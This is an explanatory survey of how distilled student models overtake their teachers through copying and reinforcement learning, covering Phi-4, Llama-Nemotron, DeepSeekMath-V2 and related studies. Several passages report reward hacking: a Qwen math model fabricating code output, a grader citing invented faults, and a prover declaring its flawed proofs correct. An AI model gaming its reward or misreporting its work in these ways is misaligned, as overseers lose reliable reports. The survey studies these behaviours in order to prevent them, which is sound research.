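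Phi-4's low SimpleQA score is partly deliberate, because its developers trained it to decline questions it probably couldn't answer. This lowers the score slightly by removing lucky guesses. But they estimate that small models can answer only 5 to 10 percent of these questions, so guessing would not have brought Phi-4 close to GPT-4o's 39.4.

A side experiment separates skill from knowledge more directly. The developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text and compared it with Phi-4's predecessor, which was also trained on web data. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

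### The charge of contamination

A student can also appear to beat its teacher because test questions leaked into its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found reason to suspect this of Phi models. They commissioned 1,205 new problems to match a popular public test, and Phi models of almost every size did better on the public problems than on the new ones. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6 percent on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them, so it had not merely memorized answers.

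Microsoft tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, whose 78 distinct questions appeared after the developers had collected all the training data. Phi-4 averaged 91.8 points out of 150, ahead of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 at 89.8, as McKay reported in *Phi-4*. GPT-4o also scored lower than Phi-4, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4, A Small AI Model With Big Math Skills*. The developers had seen the scores of two other candidate models before choosing the final one, but all three averaged above 89, so the choice can't explain much of the result.

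This is good evidence that the lead in mathematics was real. The evidence is weaker for GPQA. Its questions were written to be original, and the developers removed training text that shared long runs of words with the test, but they acknowledge that this filter can miss rephrased questions.

### Phi-4-reasoning and a stronger teacher

In 2025 Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4 further with a better teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe choosing over 1.4 million prompts near the limit of Phi-4's ability and training the model on o3-mini's reasoning and answers to them.

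They then added a short stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares a student's attempts at the same question. This stage ran for 90 steps on about 6,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched the key, with adjustments for length, repetition and format. They called the resulting model Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

| Test | After copying | After reinforcement learning | Teacher (o3-mini, high effort) |
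|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.6 | 81.3 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.1 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.8 | 53.6 | 67.5 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics) | 76.6 | 81.9 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | 67.1 | 69.3 | 77.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.8 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1736 | 1723 | 2130 |

The short stage closed about three-quarters of the gap to the teacher on AIME 2025, a contest held after the developers had finalized the training data. The stage didn't improve programming performance, which is unsurprising because it included no programming problems. The teacher kept its lead on six of the seven tests.

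The exception was Omni-MATH, a collection of over 4,000 problems on which o3-mini struggled with geometry and discrete mathematics. The student led by 2 points there before reinforcement learning, but the teacher's score varied by about 5 points between runs, so that lead could easily be chance. Its 7-point lead after reinforcement learning is more convincing. Abdin and colleagues also found that the student could pass the teacher's ordinary AIME 2025 accuracy when it made many attempts at each problem, but the student had more tries than the teacher in that comparison.

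Phi-4-reasoning also shows that Phi-4 was large enough to beat GPT-4o, its old teacher, at tasks where it had earlier lost. After training on answers from o3-mini, a better teacher, and before any reinforcement learning, it scored 83.4 on IFEval to GPT-4o's 81.8, and 92.9 to 84.9 on a stricter version of HumanEval. It still scored below o3-mini on both tests.

The training made Phi-4-reasoning-plus better at using facts it was given, but did not improve its memory for facts. On Kitab, a test that asks for books by a given author that meet some condition, Phi-4 recalled 8.2 percent of the correct titles from memory and Phi-4-reasoning-plus recalled 6.3 percent. When the developers supplied the relevant information in the prompt, Phi-4 gave 68.1 percent of the correct titles and Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave 75.4 percent.

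### Filtering a teacher's pictures

Checked answers can also lift a student above its teacher outside mathematics and code. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on models that generate pictures from text in *What to Practice and What to Trust* (November 2026). The student was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning had made it much better at drawing the right number of objects in the right places.

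Two versions of the student were trained on the same 1,000 prompts, such as "a cup below a chair." One learned from the teacher's first picture for each prompt. The other learned from the first picture that passed a checker, a program that detects objects, counts them and compares their positions. The training was otherwise identical, so any difference between the two versions must come from the choice of pictures.

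On 1,400 new prompts about counts and positions, the untrained student scored 56.8 and the teacher 85.4. The student that copied the teacher's first pictures reached 84.8, while the student that learned from checked pictures reached 90.5. Checking helped in all eight training runs. It raised scores more on counts, where the teacher made more mistakes, than on positions.

On a separate set of 430 prompts, Wang and colleagues let the checker choose the best of several teacher pictures. One picture from the student scored 91.4, between the teacher's best of two (91.1) and best of four (93.6). The student had learned to do in one try roughly what the teacher and checker could do together in two or three. This improved on the teacher's single try, but a developer who generated four pictures with the teacher and let the checker choose could still do better.

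The advantage was also narrow. On all three public tests, the student's total was below the teacher's, for example 89.7 against 93.1 on GenEval. Its pictures were less varied too. With Qwen-Image, a teacher from another model family, checking added a similar 5.5 points, but the student still scored below the teacher, 83.9 against 86.1. Models did all the scoring.

The student also learned the checker's mistakes. The checker judged "on top of" by the positions of the objects, so it accepted a cup floating above a table. The teacher had learned from a similar rule and often drew floating objects. When Wang and colleagues used a checker with a second model to confirm that the objects touched, the student's score on such prompts rose from 84.2 to 89.9. They then put floating objects back into 98 of the 1,000 training pictures, and the score fell to 76.1. The student's scores for counts and positions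 barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop.

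## Llama-Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning after copying

Phi-4-reasoning-plus closed much of the gap to its teacher with only 90 steps of reinforcement learning. In 2025 Nvidia used the same two stages, copying and then reinforcement learning, on a far larger scale. Its student, the 253-billion-weight Llama-Nemotron Ultra, outscored its teacher on most of the tests they shared. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek had released openly early that year. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) names the teacher, describes every stage and gives the student's scores before and after reinforcement learning, which makes this the clearest known case of a large student overtaking its teacher.

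### Making the copy

Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and removed or shrank some of its parts so that it would take less compute to run. It then trained the model on 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of ordinary pretraining to recover the lost performance. Before any training on R1's reasoning, the model scored 80.4 on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 69.6 for the original Llama.

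The developers then collected R1's solutions. For mathematics, they took problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition students, and extracted the final answers from the discussions. R1 attempted each problem 16 times, and the developers discarded solutions whose answers didn't match the extracted one. Where a discussion gave no answer, they treated the most common answer among the solutions as correct, as Microsoft had for Phi-4. They did the same for science questions without a known answer. For code, they checked that R1's programs had valid syntax, but the report mentions no tests of whether the programs worked. For chat, they used a reward model to choose among several R1 responses.

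This produced about 3.9 million examples with long reasoning, of which only 8,574 were for chat. Other models wrote most of the remaining 29 million examples, which had short answers so that users could switch the long reasoning off.

The resulting copy scored 5 to 10 points below R1 on tests of science, recent competition mathematics and programming. Nvidia's developers had copies with higher scores, but they began reinforcement learning from an earlier one because it led to a better final model. This may be because a copy trained for longer follows its teacher's habits too closely to try much else.

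### Ten days of trial and error

Nvidia used GRPO for the next stage, as Microsoft had for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Each round had 72 questions, and the model made 16 attempts at each. The run took about 140,000 hours of H100 chip time, or roughly ten days on 576 chips.

To remove questions that were too easy, the developers had Llama-Nemotron Super, a smaller model in the same family, try each one eight times, and dropped those it solved at least six times. They also raised the difficulty gradually, moving from batches made up mostly of questions Super often solved to batches made up mostly of questions it rarely solved. A comparison run without this ordering was less stable and had lower accuracy.

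The checker was a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which judged whether the student's answer matched a reference answer that could be a number, a sentence or a paragraph. A model can recognize that two descriptions of a chemical reaction agree without being able to work out the reaction. Using a model as the judge let Nvidia train on science questions whose answers are too varied for a simple text comparison, although the judge could make mistakes and someone had to supply the reference answers.

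| Test | Copy | Final student | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH500 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83.2 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Arena Hard (chat, with a model as judge) | Not reported | 87.0 | 92.0 |

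Most of the student's leads are tiny. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 2.5-point lead is less than one problem. Nvidia also chose which version of the student to keep partly by its scores on some of the reasoning tests, which favors the student in a close comparison. The GPQA lead of about nine questions out of 198 is more convincing. The student had clearly caught up with R1 in mathematics and code, and it had probably passed R1 in science.

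The ten-day run's share of the improvement is harder to determine because two shorter stages followed it. One trained the student for fewer than 120 steps on instructions that a program can check, and the other trained it for 30 steps to improve its chat. Super skipped the ten-day run but had the instruction training and a longer version of the chat training. Its AIME 2025 score still rose from 50.0 to 60.0, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 40.9 to 45.5, so the short stages may account for part of Ultra's gains in math and coding. On GPQA, Super gained only 2.9 points, compared with Ultra's 9.6, which supports Nvidia's view that the long run was responsible for the improvement in science.

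Ultra's chat result is not a fair measure of how far a student can go in chat, because Ultra had only 30 steps of chat training, with a learned reward model in place of an answer key. Super had two rounds of 500 steps, which raised its Arena Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1, and the finished Super scored slightly higher than the much larger Ultra. With more chat training, Ultra might have come closer to R1.

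Ultra also overtook R1 at judging other models' answers, a task Nvidia had not trained it for. On JudgeBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, Ultra scored 79.1 to R1's 73.1. It led by 11 points on knowledge questions and 9 on mathematics, tied on code and trailed by 1 on reasoning. These are mostly subjects with right answers, so the result is little evidence of whether Ultra would be a better judge of an essay. It does show that a student can become better than its teacher at judging answers in fields where training with checkable answers made it better at solving problems.

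### Copying, checking and both

Nvidia reserved the long run for Ultra because it had found in early experiments, as DeepSeek had, that small models gained less from reinforcement learning than from copying. Another Nvidia team soon showed that small models benefit from reinforcement learning if they copy first. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) took two public models trained to copy R1, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and used reinforcement learning to train them on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then 8,520 programming problems. The larger student's score rose from 50.2 to 67.4 on AIME 2025 and from 53.1 to 61.1 on LiveCodeBench.

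R1 is nearly fifty times the student's size and still led on six of the seven tests for which the team listed scores for both. The exception was HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, where the student scored 46.4 to R1's 41.7. The training set may have limited the student. Chen, Yang and colleagues had R1 try each problem eight times and discarded those it consistently failed, because many of these had garbled text or wrong answers. This was a sensible way to clean the data, but it also removed problems that were too hard for R1. A teacher can therefore limit what a student learns even when the student is graded only against an answer key.

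Mathematics training alone raised the larger student's LiveCodeBench score by 5.8 points. This makes it plausible that Ultra's ten-day run on mathematics and science also improved its programming.

The quality of the copy matters less once the student trains with reinforcement learning against a checker. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, applied the same reinforcement learning to two students that had copied different amounts of R1's work. One led the other by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before this training and by 1.6 points after it.

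A stricter comparison uses the same questions for copying and reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, using small student models from three families and averaging their scores on three mathematics tests. The teacher was a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5-billion-weight teacher.

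| Student | Untrained | Copying | Reinforcement learning | Copying, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Copying followed by reinforcement learning scored highest every time, though by only about a point or less for the Qwen models. Gemma and Llama gained over 6 points from copying first. They started much lower, and reinforcement learning has little to reinforce when a student rarely succeeds. Students trained with both methods also had more training in total, which may explain the smallest differences. Even with both methods, the smallest Qwen model finished at 41.6, below its teacher's 64.6.

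Filtering the teacher's answers did not make copying work well. Javaheri and colleagues gave the teacher eight tries per question and kept one correct solution. The average score rose by less than a point for Qwen students with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and a student with 1.5 billion weights did much worse.

Copying a good teacher can correct a bad method that an answer key rewards. Copying beat reinforcement learning for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 84.7 to 79.3. This model often wrote Python code to solve a problem and then made up the code's output. Its guesses were right often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit, since only the final answer was checked. The teacher's solutions contained no code, so the student that copied them lost the habit.

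These results apply mainly to short solutions. The students could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, while Nvidia allowed Ultra about 32,000 in its tests. When Javaheri and colleagues replaced the usual teacher with Qwen3-14B, which tends to reason at length, the 7-billion-weight student's average fell from 80.1 to 54.4. Some of the student's answers may have been cut off at the token limit.

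Javaheri and colleagues attribute the two methods' different effects to their training goals. The copying loss becomes very large when a student gives almost no probability to something its teacher often writes. The student therefore spreads its probability over all of the teacher's approaches, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty, so a student can earn full reward by always using one successful approach, even if it loses the others. In their tests, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single try more, but copying gave a larger increase in the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries.

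### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A student whose score rises from 20 to 60 percent may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish the two, researchers give the model hundreds of tries at each problem before and after training. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the trained model should solve some problems that the original, or base, model never solves.

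The best-known study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It tested models on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given a few tries at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, then tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

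| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, accuracy on a single try nearly tripled, while the share the model could solve in 256 tries fell by 5 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a base model given many tries solved 23 of the 30 problems, while its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this analysis covered only two problems. This work by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

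They reached a more favorable conclusion about copying, because a 7-billion-weight model trained to copy R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many tries the two were given. This suggests that a student can gain new abilities by copying a teacher, whereas reinforcement learning with a checker only helps it use the abilities it already has.

#### The trouble with many tries

A model given many tries can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. They found at least one sound solution to five of six problems for the base model, excluding an ambiguous case, and to four of six for the trained model.

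Even careful readers can miss errors in a model's solution. Yue and colleagues print two solutions as correct, but one of them, to a problem about 900 residents who own various items, contains two errors. The model adds up the four groups of owners and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73. Its method was right, so the example doesn't refute their finding, but it shows that a high score over many tries can include some luck.

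Programming is a better test because a wrong program rarely passes a thorough set of tests by chance. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did add ability in programming. They gave a 7-billion-weight copy of R1 1,024 tries at each LiveCodeBench problem, both before and after reinforcement learning, and the version with reinforcement learning stayed about 10 points ahead throughout. With 64 tries, it solved problems that the original copy never solved, 23 in one edition of the test and 30 in another. ProRL, another Nvidia project from 2025, also reported that after much longer training, a small model could solve problems that its starting model could not.

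Yue and colleagues had seen the usual pattern in code too, including with models trained by other teams. The training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that a public problem set used by DeepCoder, one of those teams, let some wrong programs pass. When they mixed problems with this flaw into their own training, accuracy on new problems suddenly dropped. They also found that training on the hardest 2,200 mathematics problems improved their small model more than training on the full set of 49,000.

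#### Why hard problems get left behind

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tracked how training changed a model's results on individual questions. Their 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 61 to 74 percent, while the share of questions it solved at least once in 256 tries stayed at 97 percent. Most of the gain came from questions it already solved fairly often. After training, it never solved three of the 18 questions it had previously solved only one to four times in 256 tries. Hard questions seldom produce a training signal, and changes that help with easier questions can make correct solutions to the hard ones even rarer.

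Yet Kim and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that training only selects solutions the model was already producing. When they trained the base model on its own correct solutions, its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. When they trained it on correct solutions from a version trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose to 74.2 percent, close to that version's 74.8. Both sets of solutions had passed the same check, so the second set must have contained something useful besides correct final answers. Kim and colleagues couldn't identify it from the length of the solutions or from how often they included phrases such as "let's verify."

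Kim and colleagues also tested why copying adds ability. They trained a student on a stronger model's solutions, but only to questions the student could already solve at least once in 256 tries. Its accuracy rose from 60 to 68 percent, but with many tries it did no better than before. In contrast, a public copy of R1 built from the same base model solved 70.0 percent of AIME 2025 problems in 256 tries, compared with 56.7 percent for the base model. Kim and colleagues concluded that copying adds ability only when the teacher supplies new knowledge. But the R1 copy also had a different teacher and learned from about 800,000 examples, while their student learned from fewer than 30,000, so knowledge was not the only difference. A later version of the paper, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, presents the explanation as a conjecture.

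#### The 2026 replies

More recent work accepts that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to expand what a model can solve, and examines whether that failure can be avoided. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also attributes the failure to the lack of a training signal from the hardest questions, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable a model to solve some of those questions.

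*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps can create the ability to solve problems that combine them. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently. It would complete the proof about once in 70,000 tries, so a researcher who gave it 256 tries would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. If training on easier problems raised its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it would succeed about once in 13 tries. In such cases, the model could already do each step, so whether training gave it a new ability or made it more reliable depends on how many tries the researcher allows.

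The newest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), takes a position between the two camps, arguing that reinforcement learning adds a few decisions that the base model would not make. It examined one trained model on hard competition problems by altering what the base model did and comparing the results. If its account holds more widely, the base model could assign high probability to most of a trained model's solution, even though the solution depends on a choice the base model would not have made. That would reconcile Yue and colleagues' finding about probable solutions with real gains on hard problems, but one model is not enough evidence to be sure.

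### What the dispute means for a student's ceiling

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a student can overtake its teacher. The Qwen model they tested solved 10 percent of new problems in one try and 69 percent in 256 tries. If a teacher solves 40 percent in one try, a student like this can already solve enough problems to beat it, and only needs to solve them more reliably. In practice, training closed only a small part of the gap between one try and 256. With all six algorithms they compared, the trained model's single-try accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the share of problems the base model could solve in 256 tries.

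On this view, pretraining and copying set the student's ceiling, and the checker helps the student get closer to it. Once the student reaches that ceiling, it needs more pretraining or another teacher to improve further. It would then have to keep learning from stronger models to stay near the frontier, even in mathematics.

If Chen, Yang and colleagues are right, a follower could get a good start by copying its teacher once, then improve beyond the teacher's level with harder problems, reliable checks and more computing power.

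Ultra's results are consistent with both views. Nvidia published Ultra's average accuracy on single tries, but not how many problems Ultra or its copy could solve given hundreds of tries. The other studies compare trained students with their own earlier versions. To show that a student can solve problems its teacher can't, researchers would have to give the teacher hundreds of tries too.

### Learning from both at once

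Nvidia finished copying from R1 before the ten-day run. Several methods from 2026 instead use the teacher and the checker together. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave more weight to teacher corrections that agreed with checked outcomes.

A simple combination rewards the student for correct answers and penalizes it for moving away from the teacher. The penalty is the average of log s(y) − log t(y) over the student's own answers, where s(y) and t(y) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to an answer y. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible student gives each answer a probability proportional to

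t(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

Suppose the teacher is right 40 percent of the time, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. The best student would be right about 83 percent of the time. The checker raises the student above its teacher by shifting probability toward right answers, but an answer the teacher would never give still has a probability of zero. A smaller penalty makes the teacher's rare answers easier to reach, and without the penalty the student is no longer limited to answers the teacher could give.

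ExOPD, a method from February 2026, takes the reward from the teacher itself. It compares the teacher with a reference model, for example the teacher before its own reinforcement learning, and pushes the student further in the direction in which the teacher moved. If r(y) is the reference model's probability for an answer, the best student gives it a probability proportional to

r(y) × (t(y)/r(y))^λ

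When λ is 1, this is ordinary copying. ExOPD sets λ above 1. If the reference model chooses the right answer 40 percent of the time and the teacher 60 percent, a λ of 1.5 takes the student to about 69 percent. Its developers reported that ExOPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and code. They also used reinforcement learning to train copies of one model as specialist teachers in different subjects, and a single student trained from all of them outperformed the specialists.

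ExOPD doesn't need a checker to grade the student's answers, because the difference between the teacher and the reference model already reflects what the teacher learned from earlier checking. But the method amplifies mistakes as much as improvements. If reinforcement learning had lowered the teacher's accuracy on some question from 60 to 40 percent, the same λ would lower the student's to 31 percent. ExOPD also requires probabilities from both models. A follower can get these from open models such as R1, but generally not from closed ones, whose developers also don't offer the versions from before reinforcement learning.

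## Mathematical proofs in prose and DeepSeekMath-V2

Most of the mathematics problems that Nvidia used to train Ultra had a short final answer, which a checker can match without looking at the reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Many other problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to match because the whole solution is the argument.

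*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often accept others that have obvious flaws. Proof in ordinary prose is a partially verifiable domain, because mathematicians usually agree on whether an argument holds, but checking it takes an expert's time. To automate the check, a developer can translate the proof into a formal language such as Lean, or train a model to grade the prose.

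### What Lean checks

Lean can check every step of a proof, but first someone has to translate the proof into formal language. This used to take a great deal of labor. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. AI translation became practical in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

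The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a properly written statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

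That mistake is fairly harmless, because the false statement can't be proved. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the formal version accidentally required a and b to be equal, a short proof that the nth root of 2 is not a fraction would pass without solving Fermat's problem.

Checking the formal statement of a theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof. Even so, Lean is far stricter than any human or model that grades prose proofs.

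### Training a grader, and a second grader to check it

In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in prose and grades them without using Lean. DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving and had one of its own models write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

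The developers next used reinforcement learning to train a grader, which had to list a proof's faults and then score it. If its response was in the right format, its reward was

grader's reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step divides by zero. A grader that misses this error but gives the proof 0 for a nonexistent error in the fifth step still earns full reward. It reaches the right score by bad reasoning, the same problem that made final answers inadequate.

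To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the grader's reports, judging whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. The developers trained a second grader on these judgments and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so inventing a fault reduced the first grader's reward. The average rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the second grader supplied both the reward and the ratings, so the first grader may partly have learned to write reports that the second grader rates highly.

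### Paying the prover to admit mistakes

The developers then trained a prover, the model that writes the proofs, with the first grader's scores as its reward. They found that when the prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the grader could easily find faults. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

prover's reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

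The assessment score is high when the prover gives its proof the same score as the grader does and the second grader rates the prover's comments as fair. The table shows the maximum reward a prover can get in five cases.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (small gaps) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (small gaps) | 1 | 0.50 |
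| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't solve a problem does best to report that it failed. If it finds an error it can fix, it does better to correct it before finishing, which is the behavior the developers wanted.

### Labeling harder proofs with more computation

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. A grader trained only on the early proofs would have fallen behind, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding about stronger writers. To address this, the developers had the grader examine each new proof many times.

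When a report claimed a fault, the second grader checked the claim several times, and the report counted only if most checks confirmed the fault. If enough confirmed reports gave a proof the same lowest score, that score became its label. If no claimed fault was confirmed, the label was 1. The developers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They trained a better grader on the new labels, used it to train a better prover, and repeated the cycle. In the last two rounds, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

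Some arithmetic shows why this could work. If the grader detects a certain fault in only one reading out of five, 64 independent readings will almost certainly detect it at least once. But if the grader also reports a nonexistent fault in 5 percent of its readings of a sound proof, 64 readings will raise at least one false alarm about 96 percent of the time, so nearly every sound proof would look suspect without the second grader.

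Rereading a proof can't reveal a fault that the grader always misses. If one flawed proof in a hundred contains only such faults, the grader will accept it as readily as a sound proof, so the accept ratio can't rise above 100. A ratio of 100 is still far better than most model graders achieve, but Lean has no comparable limit.

### Gold-medal scores

DeepSeek tested the final model on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates.

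| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The two olympiad scores would have earned gold medals. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant that year got 90.

These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, producing 4,096 grading reports before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports, mostly ones in which it had found faults, and wrote a revised proof from every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 gradings, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-rated proofs. The scores therefore measure both how well the model could write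 proofs and how well it could identify its best ones.

All three contests were over before DeepSeek published, so solutions were already online and the model could have seen some of them. An Nvidia system has since passed a cleaner test of the same general approach. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra to write, check and revise proofs in prose, with no formal prover or internet access. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, enough for gold.

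DeepSeek also tested DeepSeekMath-V2 against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of its own problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher in all five subject areas, but DeepSeek's final grader did the scoring, which favored a model trained to score well with that grader or a closely related one.

Better evidence comes from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, with proofs graded by experts. In the scores that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat Google's IMO gold-medal system on the basic half, 99.0 to 89.0, and lost on the advanced half, 61.9 to 65.7. DeepSeek's own experts graded its proofs, so a small difference means little. But DeepSeek was clearly close to Google, one of the leaders, within months of Google's gold medal.

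### Human labels without an outside teacher

People wrote the problems and grading criteria, scored the first proofs and the reports from the first grading model, and reviewed difficult proofs until automatic labels replaced theirs. They didn't have to write example proofs for the student to copy. An expert who could recognize a gap in an argument was useful even without knowing how to solve the problem.

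Shao and colleagues name no outside teacher at any stage, and no part of their method requires a stronger model. The grader, the prover and the model that wrote the first proofs all descended from versions of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Other companies' models may still have contributed. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the grader's starting model on mathematics and programming data, whose source the paper doesn't give, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers.

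DeepSeek did learn something from a leading lab, Google, without copying any of its models' outputs. Google's system had won its gold medal in the summer of 2025 by working in prose, which Shao and colleagues cite as proof that models could check complicated arguments. Knowing that a method can work makes it easier to justify the cost of trying it, and restricting access to a model cannot keep that knowledge from competitors.

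### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By late 2026 the leading models had moved from contest problems to research. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which reported solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

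Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Such dependence is a particular risk when a model writes hundreds of papers at once. For example, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other new results in the release.

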